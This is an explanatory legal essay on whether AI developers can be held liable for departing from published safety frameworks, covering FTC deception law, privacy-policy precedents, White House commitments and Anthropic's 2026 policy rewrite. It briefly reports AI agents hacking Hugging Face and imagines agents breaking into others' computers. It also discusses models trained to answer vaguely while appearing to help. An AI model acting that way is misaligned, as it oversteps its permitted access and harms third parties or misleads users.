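# Legal liability for failing to follow published AI safety policies

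## What AI safety policies promise, and who might enforce them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks. These documents set out how the companies will test their models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and which precautions they will take when a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework. No statute required companies to write the earliest frameworks, so liability for failing to follow one depends largely on general rules about advertising, contracts, accidents, share sales and company directors, which courts developed for other businesses.

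In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems, but also the weakest institutional design of the six. The paper uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, which requires that outsiders can observe the conduct and that a competent body can demand a justification for it and impose consequences. A published framework helps outsiders observe a laboratory's conduct, and lawsuits and enforcement actions are one way to demand justifications and impose consequences.

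Most American cases that seek to hold AI developers liable for breaking their published safety policies are still undecided, so much of the legal analysis relies on inference from older disputes, such as those over website privacy policies. A few states have begun to legislate. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

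### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic keeps a public log of every version of its framework since the first, in September 2023, which makes changes easy to trace. The policy has long relied on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before ordinary precautions are no longer enough. Some thresholds were numerical. *Responsible Scaling*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, quotes an early one for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. A model reached the threshold if it passed at least half of a list of tasks, where a pass meant succeeding in one attempt out of ten. Later thresholds are stated in words, such as the one Anthropic added in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

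A breach is easier to prove when a policy's threshold is a number of passed tasks, which a court could count, than when it is "substantial" help from a model, which takes expert judgment to assess. Most of the experts work for the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

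Developers run tests, which they call evaluations, to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The first RSP set a three-month interval between rounds of testing, and the second lengthened it to six months.

A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic grouped these into numbered standards such as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The standards had one part on deployment, to stop customers misusing the model, and another on security, to stop thieves copying its weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anthropic's deployment plan of October 2024 had four layers: checks on who gets access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the safeguards.

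AI safety policies set conditions for release that combine thresholds, tests and safeguards. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds that the existing ASL-2 standard sufficed. It could also deploy a model that had crossed a threshold, provided it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. A further clause covered cases where a model needed those safeguards but Anthropic could not implement them. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, and since April of that year it has made clear that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require a pause. Because that provision permits a pause without requiring one, it gives nobody grounds for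 complaint if the company continues development.

Anthropic calls the RSP a living document and logs each amendment. By July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the company had issued nine versions, five of them that year. A claimant has to establish which version was in force on the day of the alleged breach, and a small edit could decide the claim. In version 3.3, for instance, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Employees can report suspected violations, anonymously if they wish, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with power to elect directors, can ask for outside review of the company's risk reports. None of these provisions gives an outsider a right to enforce the policy.

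Anthropic now has two frameworks. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 as the one for complying with SB 53 and other regulations. Whether a statutory claim exists at all may depend on which framework the developer departed from.

### Facts, promises and aspirations

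The sentences in these documents look alike on the page, but their legal weight varies a great deal.

A statement of present fact is true or false when the company makes it. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub that its models are protected by "two-party controls, with explicit per-user access validation and multifactor ...". An investigator could check this against access logs. If one engineer could open the files alone at the time, the statement was false, regardless of what the company planned to do.

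Promises about future conduct are harder to handle. The same page promises that when models reach certain thresholds, "we will implement additional safeguards around security and deployment." If a model reached a threshold and Anthropic did not add the safeguards, it would have broken its promise but would not necessarily have lied. In a fraud case, the court asks whether the speaker intended to keep the promise when making it. In a contract case, that intention hardly matters, but the claimant has to show that the promise was part of a bargain between the two sides.

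Aspirational statements, such as "Safety is our priority," make no commitment that anyone could check. Anthropic's reference to its "fundamental commitment to safety" is nearly as vague. Such language rarely supports a legal claim on its own.

Actual policies mix the three. On the Transparency Hub, Anthropic writes that before releasing new models it conducts "thorough testing to identify potential risks". This reads as a statement of fact, but it appears in a list of techniques that Anthropic says it "may employ", and a defence lawyer would point to the word "may". Anthropic also writes there that it publishes its risk reports every three to six months. It had added these reports to the policy only five months earlier, so the sentence describes a schedule as if it were an established practice. Anthropic expressly labelled its ASL-3 plans of October 2024 "non-binding" descriptions, while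 adding that many of the security measures were already in place. The label may protect the plans, but it would be a poor defence if the statement about existing measures were untrue.

Much the same goes for the word "voluntary", which Anthropic (2026) uses to describe the whole RSP in its announcement of version 3.0. The word means that the company chose to have a policy, but that choice does not entitle it to make false statements about what it does under the policy.

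### Who could bring a claim

Regulators have the widest reach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against deception, meaning a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. State attorneys general have similar powers under state law. California's main such law is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Where a law such as SB 53 makes the framework compulsory, the state can sue for breach of statute without showing that the company misled anyone.

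According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about their products' capabilities. A false claim about safety testing looks closer to the second kind of case, though the law firm does not discuss safety frameworks.

The terms of service are a contract between the user and the developer, so a user can sue for breach of contract if the developer breaks a promise in them. Safety frameworks usually sit on a separate page, outside those terms, which limits such claims. A user injured by the product can also sue for negligence, which requires a duty to take care, conduct below the standard of care (what a reasonable company in the developer's position would have done) and harm that resulted. In a negligence case, the framework serves as evidence.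 American courts generally let a jury hear about a company's own safety rules but do not treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself.

Bystanders, such as the owner of a website that an AI agent breaks into, have no contract and have probably never read the framework. They can sue in negligence or, in some circumstances, for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as public safety. Advocacy groups often want to sue on everyone's behalf but must first find a loss of their own. A state can sue without one. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that California's November 2026 suit alleged unfair competition and a public nuisance, and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are.

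An investor would usually sue for securities fraud, claiming that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the investor relied on it when buying or selling shares and lost money. A shareholder can also bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully.

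Directors of charities also owe fiduciary duties. Donors who gave money to a nonprofit for the safe development of AI often cannot sue if they believe its directors have betrayed that purpose. The claim usually belongs to the state attorney general, who supervises charities.

### Five terms that decide many of these claims

A statement is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable consumer or investor. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four ways in which it had not followed the letter of the policy. One round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The three-day delay probably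 would not have led any customer to cancel a subscription. The weak tests are more likely to be material, because a test that underrates a model can let it pass a release condition it should have failed.

Puffery is praise or aspiration too vague for anyone to rely on. A café that advertises the best coffee in town has not defrauded a customer who prefers another café. "We build AI people can trust" is puffery, but "an outside laboratory tested this model before release" is specific enough to rely on. Many statements fall between these two, and defendants try to show that theirs are closer to puffery.

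Reliance means that the claimant acted because of the statement. Someone who chose a chatbot for a school after reading that the developer tests every model for harm to children relied on that statement, while someone who downloaded the chatbot because a friend recommended it did not. Few users read safety frameworks, so reliance is a serious obstacle in private fraud suits. The FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but it does not have to show that any consumer acted on it.

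Scienter is knowledge that a statement was false, or reckless disregard of whether it was. Suppose a chief executive wrongly tells investors that a model passed all its safety tests. The executive acted with scienter if a report of a failed test was already on their desk, but not if the testing team had mistakenly reported a pass. Securities fraud requires scienter, but FTC deception and negligence claims do not.

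Standing is the right to bring a particular claim, and it usually depends on having suffered a particular kind of loss. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a private claimant must have lost money or property. A subscriber who paid for a service because of a false safety claim may qualify, but a neighbour who is only frightened by news of the company's experiments does not, even if the fear is reasonable.

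### The White House commitments of 2023

Before anyone can enforce a promise, someone has to find out whether the company kept it. The most systematic attempt to do that for AI developers concerns promises they made to the US government. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments cover:

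- testing by internal and external "red teams", people who attack a model to find its weaknesses
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
- protecting model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated content
- reporting publicly on capabilities and safety
- research on risks to society
- using AI on society's greatest challenges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. One indicator is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each company had itself published up to December 31, 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored one on an indicator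 if its documents showed that it had done what the text described, and zero if not.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

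A zero in these figures means that Wang and colleagues found insufficient public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not necessarily that the company broke it. For seven of the eight commitments, the companies had never promised to publish any evidence, and they may have good reasons not to disclose how they secure model weights. The exception is the commitment on public reporting, where a missing report comes much closer to a breach because the companies had promised to publish one. Even then, a company could argue that the commitment did not apply to it. The first signatories' commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and some signatories largely do not develop models at all.

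A high score also does not show that a company's published statements are true. The study relied on the companies' own documents, so a detailed but false account of a security programme would receive full marks. A deception case depends on whether the published statement was true, so the study would help a claimant mainly as a guide to which documents to demand.

Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria because the commitments, as drafted, gave no way of deciding whether a company had done enough. A judge ruling on whether a company "empowered" its trust and safety team would have the same problem. Vague drafting helps the defendant, much as it does with puffery.

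### The 2026 White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

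The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of supervising compliance, and leaves open who counts as an independent auditor and whether anyone outside the company will see the audits. A former negotiator for the government committee that reviews foreign investment observes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears only where they agree to meet regularly. The negotiator adds that the committee's lawyers would have struck out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that such a sentence is false.

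That reading is slightly too generous to the companies. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories declare at the end of the accord that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A regulator could argue that this is a public statement of present intention, and that a company with no plan to hire an auditor deceived people by signing it. The argument is untested, and "robust internal controls" is vague enough to give a company a lot of latitude in how it complies.

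The companies' later statements about their audits may matter more. The National Law Review article notes that, because companies have no duty to publish the audit reports, the public may have to take a company's word that its systems passed. "Our auditor found that the controls work" is a statement of present fact, and if false, it would expose the company to liability in a way that the accord does not. A claimant may also do better relying on the company's own framework than on the accord, because the signatories had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

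Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he mentioned the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. However, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. The agency is expected to compel documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson is also a vice chair of a new White House task force, whose work includes considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing.

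## Broken privacy promises: how the FTC came to enforce published policies

The FTC has spent almost three decades enforcing privacy policies, which companies also first wrote voluntarily. Its 1998 survey of more than 1,400 websites found that most collected personal data, but only 14% of the commercial ones told visitors anything about what they did with it. No general federal law required a privacy policy, but once a company had published one, the FTC treated a departure from it as deception, under the same law that its investigators are now applying to AI developers.

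### The deception test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter to Congress from which two commissioners dissented, explains what the agency means by "deceptive" and is still the standard test. The agency attached the letter to one of its decisions in 1984, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in 1992 (Fair, 2019).

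The FTC has to show a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. Broken promises qualify. One of the FTC's examples is Jay Norris, a company that guaranteed "immediate and prompt" delivery but did not consistently provide it. The FTC did not have to prove that the company intended to deliver late.

A company that makes an objective claim usually implies that it has grounds for it, so a claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. A developer that announces that its model is below a danger threshold implies that it has run tests that could show this. If the tests were too weak, the announcement could be deceptive even if the model later proved harmless. The FTC also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers are entitled to rely on experts. A developer would therefore gain little by calling its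 safety assessment a matter of judgment.

The reasonable-consumer requirement protects companies from eccentric readings. The FTC's example is someone who believes all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a statement can still be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable people, and accurate fine print does not necessarily correct a false headline. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. This could help a developer whose framework is read mainly by engineers and corporate buyers, who would notice a qualification that an ordinary subscriber would miss.

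The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also considers claims material if they significantly involve health or safety. A company can offer evidence to rebut the presumption.

The test does not require the FTC to prove that a company intended to deceive or that customers relied on its statement, although evidence that the company knew its claim was false helps to establish that the claim was material. The FTC could hardly have enforced privacy policies if it had needed to find customers who had acted on them, because few people read them.

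### GeoCities and Gateway Learning

The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998 against GeoCities, which hosted free personal home pages and had nearly two million members. The sign-up form included optional questions about income, education, marital status and interests. GeoCities told members that it would not give their answers to anyone without their permission. The FTC alleged that the company had given the answers to outside marketers, who used them to target advertising.

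GeoCities settled without admitting the allegations and paid no fine. The order, which became final in February 1999, barred it from misrepresenting how it collected or used personal data and required it to get parents' consent before collecting data from young children. It also required GeoCities, which had made its earlier privacy promise by choice, to post a clear and accurate privacy notice.

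Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had told customers that it would not sell, rent or loan their personal information without explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting out the information, including children's ages and sexes, to marketers. In June it revised the policy to allow this, and it kept renting out data it had collected under the old version.

The FTC brought three charges in 2004. The first two alleged that Gateway deceived customers by renting out their data while its old promise was still in effect, and by not telling them about the policy change as it had promised. The third alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Unfairness is a separate ground under Section 5 and covers substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Customers could not avoid this harm because they had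 already handed over their details. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals, and agreed not to share the older data without customers' express consent.

The unfairness charge is harder to apply to a safety framework, such as the one Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Gateway still held information that customers had given it on the old terms. A subscriber who dislikes a developer's new safety policy can usually cancel, and a developer that follows the new policy from then on keeps nothing it obtained under the old one, except perhaps prepaid fees. The deception charges apply more easily. A developer that departed from its framework in April and rewrote it in June would still be exposed to a deception charge over its conduct in April, as Gateway was for what it did before revising its policy.

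Most of these cases ended in settlements, so judges rarely had to decide whether the FTC's reading of a policy was right. One exception involved the hotel company Wyndham, which told guests that it protected their data with standard industry practices and was then hacked three times. In 2014 a federal court refused to dismiss the FTC's claim that the statement was deceptive. The parties settled before trial, so the claim was never proved.

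### Orders first, penalties later

In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a series of privacy promises. For example, users who restricted their information to friends did not know that the apps their friends used could still collect it. Facebook had also charged app developers up to $375 to join a "Verified Apps" programme and claimed to certify the security of the apps in it. According to the FTC, it had checked them no more thoroughly than any other app. An AI developer that advertised safety tests it had not run would be open to much the same accusation.

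Facebook paid nothing under the final order of August 2012. It had to stop misrepresenting its privacy controls, obtain users' express consent before overriding their settings, and set up a privacy programme that outsiders would assess every two years for 20 years.

In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had breached the order, partly by continuing to let apps collect data about users' friends while offering settings that suggested users could prevent it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, create a privacy committee of independent directors, and have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too lenient. Penalties this large are exceptional. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaching an earlier privacy order.

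Facebook's two settlements differ because the FTC Act generally sets no fine for a first act of deception. The agency can order a company to stop, and a company that then breaches the order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing breach may count as a separate violation, and the total grows quickly for a service with millions of users. The main exceptions are for companies that break a specific FTC rule or knowingly repeat conduct that the agency has condemned in an earlier case. A company may also agree to pay in a first settlement, but the FTC has had less leverage to demand this since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use its main route into federal court to recover money.

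An AI developer that misdescribed its safety testing would therefore probably face an order before a large penalty. But if the order followed the Facebook model, outsiders would assess the developer's testing for two decades, and every later statement about safety would risk a fine.

Private parties cannot sue under Section 5. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held this in 1973 in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers*, when it rejected a suit by buyers of the painkiller Excedrin who complained of misleading advertising. The court reasoned that Congress had given enforcement to an expert agency that could choose its cases in the public interest, and that private suits would upset that arrangement. Other federal courts have agreed. Most states have since passed their own consumer laws, and many of these, including California's, let private parties sue.

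### How far the analogy holds

A privacy policy tells customers what a company will do with their data, whereas much of a safety framework concerns third parties, such as the people who might die if someone used a model to make a pathogen. A subscriber who uses a chatbot to draft emails gets the same emails at the same price whether or not the developer finished its biological tests.

A developer could build a good defence on this difference. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because it assumes, following the Supreme Court, that businesses advertise what they believe consumers care about. That assumption is weaker here because developers write frameworks largely for governments, researchers and their own staff. If surveys showed that hardly any customers knew the framework existed, a developer could use them to rebut the presumption. The agency also hasn't always seen catastrophic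 risk as part of its job. Under Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as chair, FTC staff wrote that human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns".

The FTC has a good answer in its own policy statement. The agency accepts consumers' preferences without asking whether they are objectively justified. A fact can be material even if it doesn't affect the finances of a purchase, and the FTC quotes a legal treatise on the "more-or-less sentimental considerations" that ordinary people regard as important. If some customers choose a developer because they do not want to support a reckless one, a false statement about the developer's precautions affects their choice.

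The agency has acted on similar reasoning before. In 2016 it sued Volkswagen for advertising "clean diesel" cars that contained software to cheat emissions tests. The extra pollution harmed everyone who breathed it, but the FTC treated low emissions as a selling point, and Volkswagen agreed to a settlement that provided owners with up to $10 billion. The parallel is imperfect because those owners also faced a loss in their cars' resale value. But some of the risks that a safety framework covers fall on customers too. A business whose AI agent breaks into another company's computers may be liable for the damage, so it would have good reason to care how the developer had tested the agent.

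A developer might also argue that its framework contributes to public debate and is not advertising, which would give it stronger First Amendment protection. R.J. Reynolds made this argument in the 1980s about a newspaper piece it had published disputing the evidence that smoking causes heart disease. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's complaint, but the full Commission revived it in 1988 because a seller's message about the health effects of its own product could be commercial speech. The FTC (2016) has continued to apply the factors from that decision, and a framework in which a company describes the dangers of its own models would meet several of them.

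A recent state ruling supports the broader idea that companies can deceive people by failing to follow their published rules. Texas accused a social media platform of misleading consumers by saying it would remove content that violated its Community Guidelines and then not doing so consistently. A Texas court granted the state partial summary judgment in September 2026 and left penalties for trial, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The claim also covered a filter meant to protect minors, so families using the platform had an obvious interest in whether the company kept its word, an interest that is harder to show for a framework about bioweapons.

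The FTC's case would be much easier if the developer had repeated the safety promise in its marketing. A developer that writes "we test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" on a sales page for hospitals is addressing customers and offering the testing as a reason to choose its product.

### The FTC's recent stance on AI

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier orders and, where appropriate, seek to set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (DiResta, *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The 2024 order had banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, had voted against the order.

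The FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive, not of lying about its own product. The agency's later conclusion that the complaint did not meet the requirements of Section 5 therefore matters less for a developer that misstates its own safety practices. The FTC still brings cases over companies' own AI claims. In August 2026, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, it finalised orders against three firms over a supposed AI service that targeted advertisements using conversations captured by smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service relied on resold email lists. The firms agreed to pay about $930,000 in total.

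On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law in a new way. It said companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC believes that by marketing AI as a tool for solving problems, developers have represented, explicitly or implicitly, that it gives the best output reasonably achievable. A developer that deliberately steers answers towards some other objective would therefore mislead users unless it told them clearly. Ordinary mistakes, such as invented facts, would not count as deception.

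A developer's reasons for adjusting its outputs would make no difference. The FTC's main example is a company that does so to comply with Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and the agency argues that federal law overrides state laws that require deception. Disclosure would be a defence only if it were prominent. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) notes that a single notice later hidden in fine print is unlikely to be enough.

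This could create a problem for safety measures that mislead users. If a developer trains a model to give deliberately vague answers about how to culture a pathogen while appearing to help, the model is pursuing an objective that the user did not choose, whereas an open refusal would mislead nobody. A description of the practice in a published safety framework might not be prominent enough to count as disclosure. The FTC's examples concern ideology, and it seems unlikely to pursue a developer for obstructing bioweapons, but its reasoning has no obvious exception for safety.

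The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that the proposal violated the First Amendment by letting the government judge which answers are accurate. They also pointed out that the FTC had cited no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers expect. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) called the deception theory fairly aggressive and found no meaningful argument that federal law displaces state AI laws.

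Most of these objections would not apply to a case about a safety framework. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that the FTC may act on false claims about what a product can do, and on claims about security. A case over a false account of safety testing would not require the agency to judge a model's answers, and it could rest on the developer's express words instead of a general theory of what users expect. The three groups also note that the FTC's footnotes quote Anthropic's marketing of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The agency has evidently begun to treat safety language as a claim that developers make to consumers.

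Comments closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final statement would not bind courts, because it would only explain how the agency interprets Section 5. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the statement would turn principles in voluntary commitments into enforceable obligations. Section 5 already covers deceptive commitments, and the proposal would not require companies to make commitments.

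The investigation the FTC confirmed in September may test these ideas sooner. According to a source in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ferguson has since rejected the idea that such agents "break loose" with wills of their own. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he considers the developers who instruct the agents responsible.

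In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of deception.

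## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy: changing a promise or breaking it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew a public commitment to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It announced the change, published the new text and explained its reasons. Gateway Learning, by contrast, had rented out customers' data while its old promise was still in effect. No court has ruled on whether anyone can sue an AI developer for openly rewriting its safety policy, so the answer has to come from older cases, several of which involve employers that changed their policies.

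### The old promise

The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

Version 2 had an exception, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

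Anthropic later described the old promise as stronger than this. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company wrote that the previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A claimant would quote that sentence to show that the promise was clear, and Anthropic's lawyers would respond by citing the exception for rivals.

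The company had dropped narrower promises before. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That May, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It recorded both changes in the policy's changelog.

### What replaced it

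Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding standards are now recommendations for the industry. For example, a developer whose models could automate AI research should be able to make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these standards but cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

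In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. In a follow-up post, thezvi pointed out that neither situation covers the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a close rival with weaker safeguards.

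The difference began to matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus that month to disclose that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Under the current wording, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

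Under the old commitment, a model that crossed a threshold of this kind would have had to wait for stronger safeguards. The new policy requires a delay only if one of the appendix's conditions applies. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models and delay the early training of the next one by six weeks. He called the delay a proactive step and said no particular safety risk had prompted it. Unless one of the appendix's conditions applied, nobody could use the policy to demand this pause or to stop Anthropic from ending it early.

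The firm commitments that remain in version 3.4, the latest that Anthropic has logged, are largely procedural. Anthropic undertakes to:

- publish a risk report every three to six months
- publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed
- show the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees
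- obtain an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need
- commission a third party, about once a year, to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures
- protect staff who report violations from retaliation

Anthropic makes at least one substantive promise, which is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The specifics may change, but the measures must remain at least as robust. For most other safeguards, Anthropic says it will either follow the precautions it describes in its risk reports or report noteworthy deviations. It can therefore weaken a precaution and still keep its word by reporting the change, although the policy also says it should try hard to stop lasting changes from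 significantly increasing the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy itself.

Anthropic can amend the policy without giving advance notice or obtaining consent from anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was considering another update in early November to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

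The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of goals that the new policy requires, is even looser. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments. One goal was to build an automated system that would find as many ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. The archived text in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says "we will establish" such a system, but also says the company had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. Anthropic finished it in October 2026, almost three months early. If it had failed, the stated doubt would have made it very hard to argue that the goal was a guarantee.

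### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' charge

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were low-risk, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

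Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the point of the policy. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises, and that this would make it harder to trust AI companies and harder for them to coordinate with one another. But he thought it better to renounce a commitment openly than to break it silently later, and wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had said it would. He quoted Oliver Habryka, another critic, who called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic should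 never have published it, but still wanted the company held accountable for breaking it.

A court would ask more narrowly whether a particular person gave something in exchange for the promise, whether that person acted on it and lost money, and whether Anthropic meant it.

### Breach of contract

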